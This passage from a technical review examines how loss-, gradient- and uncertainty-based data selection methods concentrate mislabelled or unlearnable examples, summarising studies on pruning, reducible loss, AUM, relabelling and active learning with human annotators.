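log p(y_H | x_H, D, x, y) = log p(y | x, D, H) + log p(y_H | x_H, x, D) − log p(y | x, x_H, D).

The derivation assumes that an input without its label carries no information about any other label. This removes *x* from the second term on the right and *x*_H from the third. The second term is then the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect the ranking. The remaining terms are

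log p(y | x, D, H) − log p(y | x, D).

A cross-entropy loss is minus a log probability, so this difference equals

loss after training on D − loss after training on both D and H.

The first loss comes from the current model. The second would require another model updated on all the training data so far, so Mindermann and colleagues make three approximations. They use ordinary gradient training instead of exact Bayesian updating, train the reference model only on *H* and then leave it fixed, and make it smaller than the main model. To measure the effect, they compared each version's ranking of images with that of a computationally intensive ensemble of five networks. The rank correlation was about 0.75 with the first approximation, 0.63 with the first two and 0.51 with all three.

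The second approximation, keeping the reference model fixed, nevertheless improved the results. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, it gave 88.6% accuracy, compared with 86.1% when the reference model also trained on the selected images. The updated model became less accurate over time, and the selector chose more mislabelled images late in training. Any method that updates its reference model, as *BLADE* does, has to avoid this problem.

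### What the reference model must not have learned

The reference model has to give wrong labels a low probability, which is easy when the errors are random, but it does not have to be very accurate. On CIFAR-10, a reference model with 21 times fewer parameters than the main model was 11.5 percentage points less accurate but still sped up training at least as much as a full-sized one.

Systematic label errors are harder for selection methods to handle. In one test on handwritten digits, Mindermann and colleagues relabelled about half of the examples in the categories that a trained model most often confused, so that about half of the 2s were labelled "5". Selection by loss and by gradient norm performed worse, but selection by reducible loss still worked well. It also worked well on a set of artificial digits that each had more than one plausible label.

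This protection depends on the labels in the reference model's training data. Suppose a new main model gives each of the ten digits equal probability, so its loss on every image is 2.30. For a picture of a 2 mislabelled "5", a reference model trained on correct labels might give "5" a probability of 0.01. The reference model's loss is then 4.6 and the reducible loss is −2.3, so the selector rejects the picture. But if half of the 2s in the reference data are also labelled "5", the reference model learns to give each label a probability of about 0.5. Its loss is then 0.69 for either label, and the mislabelled 2s have the same reducible loss, 1.61, as the correctly labelled ones.

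The reference data does not have to be perfectly clean. For Clothing-1M, Mindermann and colleagues trained the reference model on 10% of the same noisy training set, and it reached only 62% accuracy. Many of the errors were presumably too irregular for it to predict. Developers without spare data can split the training set in half, train a reference model on each half, and use each model to score the other half, so that no model scores an image it may have memorised. The researchers found that this worked on clean data, but it would not remove a systematic error present in both halves.

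Reducible loss may also discard valid but unusual data. In another experiment, 20 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100 supplied 80% of the images. Loss and gradient norm selected more images from the rare categories than uniform sampling did, and reducible loss selected somewhat fewer. Selecting fewer helps average accuracy when those categories are just as rare when the model is used, but Mindermann and colleagues warn that it could hurt performance on minority groups.

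### Dropping the very hardest examples

Keeping the hardest images can also lower accuracy when developers prune a dataset before training. Paul and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by EL2N and trained networks on 40% of them at a time, starting with the easiest and moving towards the hardest. Accuracy rose as the images got harder, then fell once the selection included the very hardest. The best selection left out the hardest 500 or so images, about 1% of the dataset.

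Paul and colleagues then replaced 10% of the labels with random ones, and the best selection left out more of the hardest images. They describe the highest-scoring images as a mixture of mislabelled images, unusual members of a category, and objects with odd backgrounds or angles. Discarding all of them can therefore remove the only examples of a rare type. The researchers recommend using a validation set to decide how many of the lowest- and highest-scoring images to remove, and advise caution when no validation set is available.

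In their original paper, Paul and colleagues also reported that selecting examples by the average gradient norm of untrained networks, which they call the GraNd score at initialisation, gives a much better training set than selecting at random. This claim later proved wrong. If it had been right, the score would have been useful for avoiding label noise, because it should hardly depend on the labels.

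Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, could not reproduce the result with either an updated version of the original code or a new implementation. He traced the problem to a bug in a software library. When the researchers asked for the network at step 0, the library treated the zero as a missing value and loaded the most recent saved network instead, so the scores came from trained networks. Untrained networks mostly ranked images by the overall size of their pixel values, which did no better than random selection. Paul and her colleagues have since withdrawn the claim. Kirsch did reproduce the main results for EL2N, and gradient norm also worked after some training.

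### Later tests of the same methods

Two studies from 2026 repeat the pruning experiments with planted noise. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, replaced 30% of the labels in three datasets, including CIFAR-10. They ranked images by EL2N and by forgetting score, which counts how often a network goes from classifying an image correctly to misclassifying it. Both scores ranked most of the mislabelled images near the top, and accuracy collapsed as they discarded the lower-scoring images.

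Discarding the highest-scoring images first instead raised accuracy at the start, and with EL2N, accuracy nearly matched what removing exactly the mislabelled images achieved. On clean data, discarding about 40% of CIFAR-10 in the usual order, lowest scores first, caused little loss of accuracy, but random pruning was only about two percentage points worse. A developer who does not know how many labels are wrong therefore risks a very large loss for a small gain by keeping the hardest images.

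Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, used a stricter budget, keeping 25% of the training images. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, training on the quarter with the highest EL2N scores gave 27.5% accuracy, against 81.8% for a random quarter. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 7.4% and 54.8%. Even on clean CIFAR-10, the highest-scoring quarter gave 83.6%, against 87.8% for a random quarter.

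In a harsher test, the labels were changed on the 25% of images with the largest gradients under a separate network. Of the images EL2N then selected, 87% had wrong labels, giving an *E* of about 3.5, close to the maximum of 4. Accuracy fell to 9%, no better than guessing among ten categories.

Horváth and colleagues also prove that selection cannot help if the AUROC, the chance that a random bad example scores higher than a random clean one, is at least 1 − *b*(1 − *b*). In that case, *E* is at least 1 at any contamination rate. For a budget of 25%, the threshold is 0.81, which is this high because moderately difficult bad examples can still miss the cutoff. In the harsher test, every loss-based score had an AUROC above 0.92.

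Their experiments with importance weights show that a high *E* can be harmless. With random label errors, sampling by gradient norm drew mislabelled images 5.9 times as often as uniform sampling at 10% noise and 2.5 times as often at 25%, but each draw had a proportionally smaller weight. Its accuracy was still higher than that of uniform sampling, at 89.3% against 87.8% with 10% noise and 86.0% against 77.7% with 25%. When the errors were on the images with the largest gradients, however, the same sampler ended at 10% accuracy. In further runs at 25% noise, the network reproduced only 9% of the wrong labels, so the cause seems to have been unstable training, which importance weights do not always prevent, rather than memorised errors.

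Horváth and colleagues also used the reducible-loss score in a weighted sampler, where it did worse than uniform sampling even on clean data and varied greatly between runs. The 2022 experiment trained on the top scorers in each batch without weights, so this was not a direct repetition, but the result suggests that the success of reducible loss depends on how a selector uses the score.

Difficulty-based selection can discard mislabelled examples. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) combines difficulty with a measure of how much predictions vary during training. With 20% label noise on CIFAR-100, its selector kept only 116 of the 10,000 mislabelled images.

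The speed gains have been harder to reproduce on language models. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, an early language model, from scratch with either Selective Backprop or reducible loss. They gave each method the same computing time as ordinary training, up to 24 hours on one graphics card. Neither method reached a lower validation loss than ordinary training on any of three text datasets. After 24 hours, the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, was 78.3 for ordinary training, 77.9 for Selective Backprop and 77.8 for reducible loss.

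Kaddour and colleagues attribute some earlier speed claims to unfair comparisons. Models usually reach their best accuracy only after the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, has fallen to its final value. Several papers, including the original one on Selective Backprop, compared a finished run of the new method with an unfinished run of ordinary training. The BERT experiments had no planted errors, so they don't measure the effect of contamination, but they lower the benefit a developer could expect in return for the risk.

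### Errors that random planting leaves out

A loss-based selector picks out random label errors unusually easily because most of them fall on clear images, whereas human annotators are more likely to mislabel hard ones. Freese and Theunissen found that a hard image's difficulty score tended to fall when it received a random wrong label, perhaps because the new label was sometimes closer to the network's prediction. In a related result from Horváth and colleagues, with 10% of the labels wrong, training on the hardest quarter of CIFAR-10 gave 46% accuracy when the errors were on images with large gradients and 27.5% when they were on random images.

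Ambiguous labels may do even less damage. Horváth and colleagues tested Food-101, a set of food photographs with many debatable labels but few plainly wrong ones. Selecting images by EL2N lowered accuracy by 8.4 percentage points compared with random selection. They kept half of the images and started from a network pretrained on other photographs, which may explain some of the difference from the CIFAR-10 results.

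The planted error rates also make the results more dramatic. In the 2022 batch experiments, about 10% of the labels were wrong and the selector kept 10% of the images, so mislabelled images could fill every training batch. If 1% of the labels were wrong, the same selector could raise the share of mislabelled images to 10% at most. Training with uniform sampling still worked well with 10% label noise in those experiments, so an equally strong *E* might cause little harm at a 1% error rate.

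The number of times a network trains on each example also matters. Horváth and colleagues trained on each selected CIFAR-10 image 640 times, which gives a network many chances to memorise a wrong label. Large language models train on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times. Both of the 2026 repeat experiments used small images and fairly small networks, and larger datasets remain untested, according to their papers.

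## Telling hard examples from mislabelled ones

A developer could train on hard examples without also selecting mislabelled ones by using a score that is high for the former and low for the latter. The loss at a single point in training doesn't work, because it is high for both. Reducible loss can separate them when the label errors are irregular, but it requires a second model. Other methods use the order in which a network learns its examples, or how closely an example resembles others with the same label.

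### The small-loss rule

The small-loss rule, a common defence against wrong labels, reverses difficulty-based selection by keeping only the examples whose loss is below a threshold. Networks tend to learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual wrong labels, so partway through training most wrong labels still have a high loss. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, used the rule to keep 60% of a CIFAR-10 training set in which 40% of the labels were wrong. Between 5% and 11% of the labels it kept were wrong, depending on how the researchers had planted the errors, so *E* was between 0.12 and 0.28.

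The small-loss rule also discards correctly labelled hard examples. Park, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Data Pruning under Label Noise via Maximizing Re-labeling Accuracy*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 in which crowd workers gave each image three new labels. About 18% of the labels in each of the three sets are wrong. When the rule selected 20% of the images, only about 0.1% of their labels were wrong. A network trained on these images reached 75.0% accuracy, slightly below the 75.6% reached by one trained on a random 20%. When the rule selected 80% of the images, accuracy was 90.1%, compared with 84.3% for random selection. The rule therefore helps when a developer discards little more than the mislabelled images, but it is a poor way to choose a small training set.

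### Following an example through training

A network that trains for long enough may fit a hard example and a wrong label equally well, but it usually learns the two differently. The area under the margin (AUM) summarizes how the network fits an example over the course of training. Before a classifier produces probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each category. The margin is the logit of the labelled category minus the largest other logit, and AUM is the average margin over all passes through the data. Unlike the margin used in active learning, this one depends on the label and can be negative.

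A sharp photograph of a cat mislabelled "dog" might have margins of −4, −3, −1 and 2 over four training passes, as the network memorises the error. A correctly labelled but blurred cat might have margins of −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. With two categories, both photographs end with a loss of 0.13, but their AUMs are −1.5 and about 0.9. The method fails when a correctly labelled cat is so unusual that the network classifies it as a dog until late in training, because its margins then change in the same way as those of the mislabelled photograph.

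*Dataset Cartography* (2020) introduced data maps, which plot each example by the average probability that the model assigns to its label during training and how much that probability varies. Examples with a high average are considered easy, those with high variation ambiguous, and those with a low average and little variation hard. The hard group can contain both mislabelled examples and correctly labelled ones that the model never learns.

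Forgetting scores depend on when a developer computes them. A network cannot forget a label it has never learned, so a plain count of forgetting events scores that label zero. This may explain why Park and colleagues, who scored CIFAR-10N after ten passes, found a slightly lower share of wrong labels in the most-forgotten fifth (17%) than in the whole dataset, while Freese and Theunissen found most of their planted errors near the top of the ranking.

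Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022), in *Metadata Archaeology*, use each example's whole loss curve instead of one number. They make probe sets of 250 examples, each containing one known type, such as typical images, atypical images, images with added noise or images with random labels. They train the network on the probes along with the rest of the data and record every example's loss after each pass. To classify an unknown example, they find the 20 probe examples with the closest loss curves and count how many are of each type. If 15 of the 20 have random labels, the estimated probability that the example is mislabelled is 75%.

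On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this method correctly identified the type of 82% of held-out probe examples when the researchers used the four types with the most distinct curves, and about 78% when they used all the types. Siddiqui and colleagues made the held-out examples in the same way as the probes, so these figures do not measure how well the method recognises natural mistakes. Some of the real ImageNet images that the method matched to the random-label probe were mislabelled, but others showed several objects or one that was hardly visible.

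They also built a selector from these estimates:

score = (probability that the label is clean + 1 − probability the model gives the label) / 2.

A clean example scores close to 1 if the model has not learned it and about 0.5 if it has. A wrong label that the method identifies with certainty also scores about 0.5. On Clothing-1M, a web dataset of clothing pictures, training on the top-scoring tenth of each batch was almost ten times as fast as uniform sampling, while selection by highest loss did badly. The method also reached higher accuracy than the published results for reducible loss, without a separate reference model. Part of that advantage may come from a rule that every batch include at least two pictures from each category, which Siddiqui and colleagues say would probably help reducible loss too.

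### Setting hardness and noise separately

In ordinary datasets, nobody knows which correctly labelled examples are hard, so researchers cannot count how many of them a filter removes. Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, solved this by controlling both hardness and label noise. They started with TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories of small photographs, and assigned eight categories to each combination of five hardness levels and five noise levels. Depending on the noise level, they replaced between 0% and 40% of the labels with random ones.

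The researchers made categories hard in three ways, each in its own dataset. In the first, each level of hardness had half as many images per category as the level below it. The second had equal numbers, but filled the easier categories with altered copies of a few photographs, so the harder ones were more varied. For the third, they changed the pixels of images to move them towards the decision boundary of an accurate classifier, and kept only the images it still classified correctly. Loss rose with hardness in all three datasets, and also with label noise.

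The table gives the survival rate of wrong labels and then of correct examples at the highest hardness level. A good filter keeps few wrong labels and many of these correct examples.

| Filter | Hard because rare | Hard because varied | Hard because near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss below the median | 31% / 3% | 27% / 38% | 18% / 46% |
| AUM above the median | 14% / 0.1% | 10% / 37% | 1% / 51% |
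| Clustering by loss summed over training | 48% / 12% | 37% / 69% | 3% / 70% |
| Clustering by centroid distance and accuracy over training | 54% / 61% | 57% / 68% | 32% / 77% |

Filtering by area under the margin (AUM) removed most of the wrong labels, but where the hard examples were rare it removed nearly all of those too. Clustering by summed loss worked very well near the decision boundary but badly on rare categories, where it was four times as likely to keep a mislabelled example as a hard, correctly labelled one.

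Forouzesh and Thiran propose the filter in the last row. Centroid distance is how far an example lies from the average of all examples with the same label, measured in the network's last internal representation. They compute it when the network first reaches 50% accuracy on its training data. In their experiments, the images in a hard category moved closer together during training, but mislabelled images looked different from the rest of the category and so did not necessarily move closer to it. This filter was the most consistent, though it separated hard examples from wrong labels poorly on rare categories, keeping 61% of the former and 54% of the latter. Summed loss did better on varied categories and led to slightly higher test accuracy on both datasets where hard examples were not rare.

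The cleanest training set does not always produce the most accurate network. On the dataset with rare categories, the AUM filter produced a set with 5% wrong labels, and the network trained on it reached a test accuracy of 23.9%. Another filter left 23% wrong labels but kept 73% of the hard examples, and the resulting network reached 32.1%. The test set contained equal numbers of examples from each category, so a filter that deleted the rare ones was bound to do badly.

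In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) compared 13 difficulty scores across eight kinds of hardness, in more than 14,000 experimental set-ups. They altered a known share of the images in a dataset and tested whether each score ranked the altered images above the others. The alterations included several patterns of wrong labels, noisy or unrelated images, and correctly labelled images with an unusual crop or zoom.

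Scores that track the model's confidence during training, including AUM and data maps, did best overall. Random wrong labels and unrelated images were much easier to detect than unusual crops or wrong labels taken from similar categories. Gradient norm did well when few images were altered but fell behind simpler scores as the share of altered images rose. All the scores became less reliable as that share approached half.

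A good result in this benchmark does not mean that a score can separate hard examples from mislabelled ones. Most of the tests compared one kind of altered image with unaltered images, so a score that ranks both mislabelled images and unusual but correctly labelled ones near the top could still do well. Seedat and colleagues say that the scores cannot be used to tell which kind of hardness a dataset contains.

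### Pruning for a model that corrects labels

Some training methods reduce the need to separate hard examples from mislabelled ones by correcting wrong labels during training. These relabelling methods train the model on the labels that its predictions suggest are reliable, and also train it to give the same prediction for differently altered versions of an image. The model then gradually learns to predict "cat" for a mislabelled cat image that resembles many correctly labelled ones. With these methods, the selector should choose a set from which the model can correct wrong labels, rather than try to avoid them.

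Park and colleagues' selector, Prune4ReL, adds images one at a time. For every image in the full dataset, it adds up the model's confidence on similar images already selected, giving closer ones more weight. It chooses the image that most increases the total benefit across the dataset. An image that already has many confident neighbours in the selection benefits little from one more, so the selector spreads its choices out.

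The researchers tested it on a noisier version of CIFAR-10N that combines the three sets of labels so that about 40% are wrong. The table shows results for a 20% budget and the relabelling method SOP+, with the enrichment factor computed from the share of wrong labels.

| Selector | Wrong labels in the selected set | *E* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 40% | 1.0 | 81.9% |
| Highest gradient norm | 91.5% | 2.3 | 15.4% |
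| Smallest gap between top two probabilities | 54.6% | 1.4 | 45.7% |
| Most forgotten | 37.7% | 0.9 | 71.1% |
| Smallest loss | 0.8% | 0.02 | 78.8% |
| Prune4ReL | 38.7% | 1.0 | 82.7% |

Selecting by gradient norm brought *E* close to its maximum of 2.5. Selecting by the gap between the top two probabilities also amplified the errors, even though that gap does not depend on the label. This suggests that crowd workers made mistakes more often on images where the gap was small.

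The small-loss set was almost free of errors but gave lower accuracy than a random set with 40% wrong labels. When each method kept 80% of the data, 26% of the labels in the small-loss set were wrong, compared with 46.5% for Prune4ReL, which kept about 93% of all the wrong labels. The two sets gave nearly identical accuracy, at 92.3% and 92.5%. Keeping most of the wrong labels is therefore much less harmful if the training method can correct them.

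How many wrong labels the network can correct depends on which ones the selector keeps. On the version of CIFAR-10N with 18% wrong labels, Prune4ReL and selection by forgetting both chose sets with 17% wrong labels. The network corrected 90% of these errors in Prune4ReL's set and 62% in the set chosen by forgetting. The approach still needs enough correctly labelled neighbours, so it should help less if annotators made the same mistake on a whole group of similar images. Relabelling also takes more computation than ordinary training, which offsets some of the computation saved by pruning.

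### Wrong labels that are easy to learn

The small-loss rule and AUM both depend on networks learning wrong labels late. Yuan and colleagues studied wrong labels that networks learn early, and call these cases mislabelled easy examples. One is a photograph of an aeroplane above a large expanse of sea, labelled "ship". The label fits a pattern that the network is learning from correctly labelled ships.

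In one experiment, researchers planted errors in 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels, with the chance of an error depending on the image's content. They trained a network on this data and recorded when it first predicted each image's given label in two consecutive passes over the data. They then sorted the 20,000 mislabelled images into five groups of 4,000, from earliest learned to latest, and combined each group with the 30,000 correctly labelled images. Each of the five new training sets had about 12% wrong labels. Networks trained from scratch on the set with the earliest-learned errors had the lowest test accuracy, and results on CIFAR-100 were similar.

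These images' positions in an early network's internal representation help explain why. In a test with 20% noise, 54% of the early-learned errors were closer to the average image of their wrong category than to that of their true category, compared with 5% of the other errors. A filter based on centroid distance would therefore tend to keep them. Forouzesh and Thiran's random label changes would have produced few such cases. Seedat and colleagues did find that distance from the category average detected mislabelling between similar categories very well. However, their example code chooses the wrong label based on the image's category, turning automobiles into trucks for instance, regardless of whether a particular automobile looks like a truck.

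This result weakens the case against selecting high-loss examples, because doing so may favour the less harmful errors while the small-loss rule keeps the worse ones. Yuan and colleagues estimated the difference in harm with influence functions, which approximate how a training example affects the loss on clean validation data. The average harm was 4.96 for the 4,000 mislabelled examples learned earliest and 3.01 for the 4,000 learned latest, so both groups increased the loss. Easy, correctly labelled images averaged −2.22, meaning that they reduced it.

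If the average for all wrong labels is about midway, at 4, a selector that picked only late-learned errors would do about a quarter less harm per error than random selection. Its wrong labels would still do more harm in total if *E* exceeded about 1.3. In Park and colleagues' tests, gradient norm had an *E* of 2.3 with 40% wrong labels and about 3.8 with 18%. Such a selector also leaves out many of the easy images that reduce the loss. The calculation is rough, since influence functions estimate small changes around one trained network and may be far off when most of the training labels are wrong. But the 15.4% accuracy of the gradient-norm set, whose errors came from human annotators, also suggests that choosing less harmful errors helps little compared with the damage from choosing so many.

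High-loss selection may not avoid the early-learned errors either. A network that fits a wrong label early in training can later predict a different one, which raises the loss on the wrong label. Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Early Cutting, relies on this rise. It removes early-learned examples if a later version of the network has a high loss on them, confidently predicts a different label, and barely changes its loss when the image changes slightly. In one test with 40% content-dependent noise, this step removed 300 more images, of which 91% were mislabelled, and accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.3%. A high-loss selector that scored images with the later network would have prioritised these same images.

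The finding matters more for judging the small-loss rule, which kept about 17% of the wrong labels at a budget of 60% under content-dependent noise. If all of these were as harmful as the earliest-learned group, they would do about a third as much harm as the wrong labels in a random 60%, rather than the 28% their number alone would suggest. The rule still removes most of the harm, but a developer checking for high loss or late learning is least likely to find the errors it leaves. Ordinary backdoored examples, which networks also tend to learn early, can pass the same check.

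## Natural errors in real datasets and developers' pipelines

Planted errors are easy to count, but they only imitate the mistakes in ordinary data. Real datasets also contain questions that no current model can learn to answer and labels that annotators got wrong because the example was confusing. Selectors favour such examples. The effect seems small for annotators' mistakes in active learning and very large in text retrieval, where passages chosen for training as difficult wrong answers are often in fact correct.

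### Questions that models could not learn

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it and picks an answer from a fixed list. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested whether active learning could reduce the number of labelled questions that such models need. The study used five models, from logistic regression to a large pretrained network, and four datasets. VQA-2 supplied 400,000 questions written by people, with 3,130 possible answers, and GQA supplied 900,000 questions generated by software. The other two were small subsets of VQA-2 about sports and food, with 20 possible answers each.

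The researchers compared eight ways of choosing questions. Three ranked questions by the model's uncertainty, and one used BALD, the score that is high when predictions are confident but conflicting. Three were versions of core-set selection, which picks examples unlike those already labelled, and one chose questions at random. Each run started with labels for between 5% and 50% of the pool, then added a tenth of the pool at a time and retrained the model.

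None of the methods reliably beat random selection, and some did worse. The main exception was least-confidence sampling, which gave a slight gain with one of the weaker networks on the two small datasets. Because the methods generally failed on those datasets too, the large number of possible answers cannot be the main cause. On VQA-2, a model that already had half the labels gained only two percentage points of accuracy from the other half, which led the researchers to suspect a problem in the data.

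Karamcheti and colleagues drew a data map of each dataset. The model never learned between 25% and 30% of the questions; the probability it assigned to the correct answer stayed low throughout training. They called a question "impossible" if this probability averaged below 0.25. The active-learning methods acquired a large proportion of impossible questions in the early rounds and moved on to easier ones only as the impossible ones ran out. Random selection picked each kind in proportion to its share of the pool.

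Karamcheti and colleagues then read 100 of the hard questions from VQA-2 and GQA. All of them fell into a few recognisable groups:

- In VQA-2, some questions require the model to read text in the picture, such as a word painted on a car.
- Others in VQA-2 require outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol on a car's bonnet.
- In GQA, some questions are underspecified. A question about what is on a shelf has several right answers if the shelf holds several objects.
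- Others in GQA require several steps of reasoning, such as finding a box, then the road beside it, then the vehicle on that road.

The paper calls these groups collective outliers, because each question looks ordinary alone but the group differs from the rest of the data. Uncertainty sampling picks these questions because the models cannot answer them, so their predictions stay uncertain. More labels do not fix this, and the method picks the same kind of question again in the next round. Core-set selection also keeps picking them, because the model never learns a useful internal representation of them and they continue to look unlike the labeled examples.

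Only some of these questions are bad data. An underspecified question with one recorded answer has an ambiguous label, which is a form of label noise. But a question about the word on a car has a good label, and a model that could read would benefit from it. Karamcheti and colleagues say that labelling errors in these datasets are too sparse to explain so many hard questions, but they don't give a measured error rate. Most of the data the selectors concentrated was data that these models could not use. Because a quarter of the pool is hard to learn, the enrichment factor for such questions can be at most 4, but a first batch made up entirely of them would teach the model almost nothing.

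To test this explanation, the researchers removed the questions with the lowest product of average probability and variability, then ran active learning again. When they removed half of the pool, active learning needed between a third and a half as many labels as random selection to reach the same accuracy. The advantage was smaller when they removed a quarter and smallest when they removed a tenth.

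The experiment does not isolate the hard groups completely. They made up at most 30% of the pool, so at least two fifths of the questions in the largest removal came from outside them. The product is also low for a question that the model learns immediately, because its probability barely varies. Removing such easy questions should help random choice more than active learning, which tends to avoid them anyway, so this flaw probably does not explain the result. But a developer could not use the same filter in practice, because drawing the map required the answers to every question in the pool, and active learning is meant to avoid the cost of collecting them all.

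### Tabular data

Uncertainty sampling does much better on small tables of measurements. Lu, Li and Lin (2023), in *Re-Benchmarking Pool-Based Active Learning for Binary Classification*, compared 17 strategies on 26 two-category datasets. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw a curved boundary between the categories, and averaged its accuracy over the whole labelling process. Uncertainty sampling had the highest average on 18 of the 26.

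The gains over random choice were modest. Average accuracy rose from 74.6% to 77.6% on a set of sonar readings, one of the largest improvements, and from 96.2% to 96.3% on a breast-cancer dataset. Ten of the 17 strategies, including several complicated methods designed to improve on uncertainty sampling, had no significant advantage over random choice on most datasets.

Lu and colleagues also explain why an earlier benchmark had ranked uncertainty sampling lower. Its developers had used logistic regression to choose the examples and a support vector machine to learn from them, but examples near one model's boundary are not necessarily near the other's. On an artificial dataset called Banana, this mismatch reduced uncertainty sampling's average accuracy to 80.5%, compared with 89.3% for random choice. A developer who selects data with a small model and trains a different one takes the same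 risk, even if every label is correct.

The data probably account for much of the difference between this benchmark and the one on visual questions. In most of the tabular datasets, the classifier can learn nearly everything, so the examples it is unsure about lie near a boundary that more labels can help it place. A visual-question dataset contains whole groups of examples that the model remains unsure about however many labels it gets. The tabular benchmark has hard cases too. On four datasets, including Banana and the medical dataset Haberman, fewer than three of the 17 strategies significantly beat random selection.

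Both studies simulated the annotator by looking up existing labels, so their results do not include the additional errors that people may make when labeling uncertain examples.

### Annotators' mistakes on selected examples

An example that is hard for a model may be easy for a person. Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Palmer (2010), in *Bringing Active Learning to Life*, had six trained annotators label the meanings of eight German nouns in newspaper sentences. For each noun, each annotator labelled 150 random sentences and 150 that a classifier had selected because it was uncertain about them. Annotators easily recognised one meaning of *Ergebnis* ("result"), a company's operating result, but the classifier had serious trouble learning it and kept selecting sentences that used it. That meaning made up 24.5% of the random sentences and 66.7% of the selected ones. Annotators labelled the selected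 sentences faster than the random ones, and the classifier trained on the selected sentences was slightly less accurate than the one trained on the random ones.

Annotators' decisions also changed what the classifier selected next. For another noun, *Resultat*, active learning with two of the annotators produced classifiers that did worse than always guessing the most common meaning. When sentences were chosen at random, the same two annotators' labels worked about as well as everyone else's. Active learning still gave the best accuracy for four of the eight nouns. Rehbein and colleagues could not tell whether annotators made more mistakes on selected sentences, because each annotator's labels led to a different selection, so they could measure agreement only on the random sentences.

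Hachey, Alex and Becker (2005) avoided this problem in *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task*. Two doctoral students in astrophysics marked the names of instruments, celestial objects and spectral features in the same 1,000 random sentences. The researchers then ranked the sentences by how strongly two models disagreed about them, to compare the sentences active learning would have chosen first with the full set. The students had annotated all the sentences under the same conditions.

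The students disagreed on about 16% of phrases in the 100 top-ranked sentences and 13.5% in all 1,000, using a count that gives extra weight to phrases whose boundaries match. If disagreement is a proxy for error, the enrichment factor is about 1.2 at a budget of 10%. Nearly all the disagreements were about where a phrase began or ended, and the top-ranked sentences contained more of the spectral features on which such disagreements were common. A sentence's score correlated only weakly with the students' agreement, between −0.09 and −0.15 depending on which score was used.

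In a live test with the same students, active learning needed 24,000 labelled words and symbols to reach a given accuracy instead of 39,000, or 38.5% fewer. The extra mistakes therefore did not cancel the benefit. The saving in money was probably smaller, since Hachey and colleagues found that high-scoring sentences generally took longer to label per word.

Untrained workers make far more mistakes than doctoral students. In *Active Learning with Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Laws, Scheible and Schütze (2011) paid anonymous online workers a cent at a time to mark names in news articles that already had correct labels. Workers labelled 52% of the relevant words correctly in the random sentences and 67% in the actively selected ones, although accuracy should have been lower on the selected sentences if they were harder. But different workers took part in the two conditions, and the least reliable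 ones contributed less to the actively selected condition.

A fairer comparison uses the 20 workers who labelled both kinds of sentence. Their average accuracy was seven percentage points higher on the random ones. This difference is not negligible, although Laws and colleagues call it low and do not consider it a significant drop. If those workers mislabelled 35% of the words in random sentences, they would have mislabelled 42% in the selected ones, an enrichment factor of 1.2, which is about the same as for the astrophysics students.

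Laws and colleagues also measured separately how wrong labels affected training and how they affected selection. A classifier trained on the workers' labels scored 70.6 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure for this task. When the researchers kept the same sentences but replaced the workers' labels with correct ones, the score rose to 81.4. When correct labels guided the selection as well, it reached 84.9. Training on wrong labels lowered the score by about 11 points, and using them to select sentences lowered it by another 3.5. Active learning still beat random selection by about seven points when both used single labels from the workers.

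These estimates of around 1.2 are far below the enrichment factors of 5 to 10 that loss-based selection can reach with randomly planted errors. They are closer to the 1.4 from Park and colleagues' crowd-labelled photographs, where the selector also used uncertainty. Uncertainty sampling can favour wrong labels only to the extent that people and models find the same examples confusing. The evidence for that overlap is consistent but limited, since both annotation studies looked at marking names in text and are more than ten years old.

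More recent work on images gives indirect evidence. For *dopanim* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2024), 20 people identified 15 animal species that closely resemble one another. Only 67% of their answers were correct. Most mistakes were between lookalikes, which a vision model also placed close together in its internal representation. People and models therefore seem to find some of the same images confusing, but the study does not measure how much more often people mislabel the images a model would select. A majority vote among about five people raised accuracy to 81%, so labelling selected images several times is a reasonable precaution, although it uses part of the budget that selection was supposed to save.

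Annotators' errors may also cluster. In *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025) used a version of CIFAR-100 in which people mislabelled 40.2% of the images. They trained a classifier to predict, from another network's internal representation of an image, whether the image's label was wrong. It was right for about 65% of the images it trained on, compared with the 50% or so that they say evenly spread errors would have given. If they did not balance the correctly and wrongly labelled images, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because always answering "correctly labelled" would have been right about 60% of the time. Where errors do cluster, a selector that keeps choosing images from one confusing region can use much of its budget on wrong labels.

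*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) proposes sending the most uncertain examples to the most accurate annotators and the easier ones to everyone else. The paper assumes that annotators mislabel uncertain examples more often but does not test this directly. Most of the labels in its active-learning experiment came from a statistical model of annotators in which the error rate depended on uncertainty.

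#### Number and position of errors

If selected examples do contain more wrong labels, the damage could come from how many there are or from where they lie. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, tried to separate these effects by simulation, using three tabular datasets and logistic regression. A different model, a random forest, first gave each example a difficulty *d* between 0 and 1, which was highest when its prediction was close to 50/50. The probability of a wrong label was then

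q = ρ + γ(d − d̄),

where ρ is the average error rate, d̄ is the average difficulty and γ sets how steeply errors increase with difficulty. Uy chose γ so that no probability reached 45%. With an average error rate of 10% and an average difficulty of 0.3, for example, the easiest examples have a 1% chance of a wrong label and the hardest have 31%. A selector that found only the hardest would have an enrichment factor of about 3.

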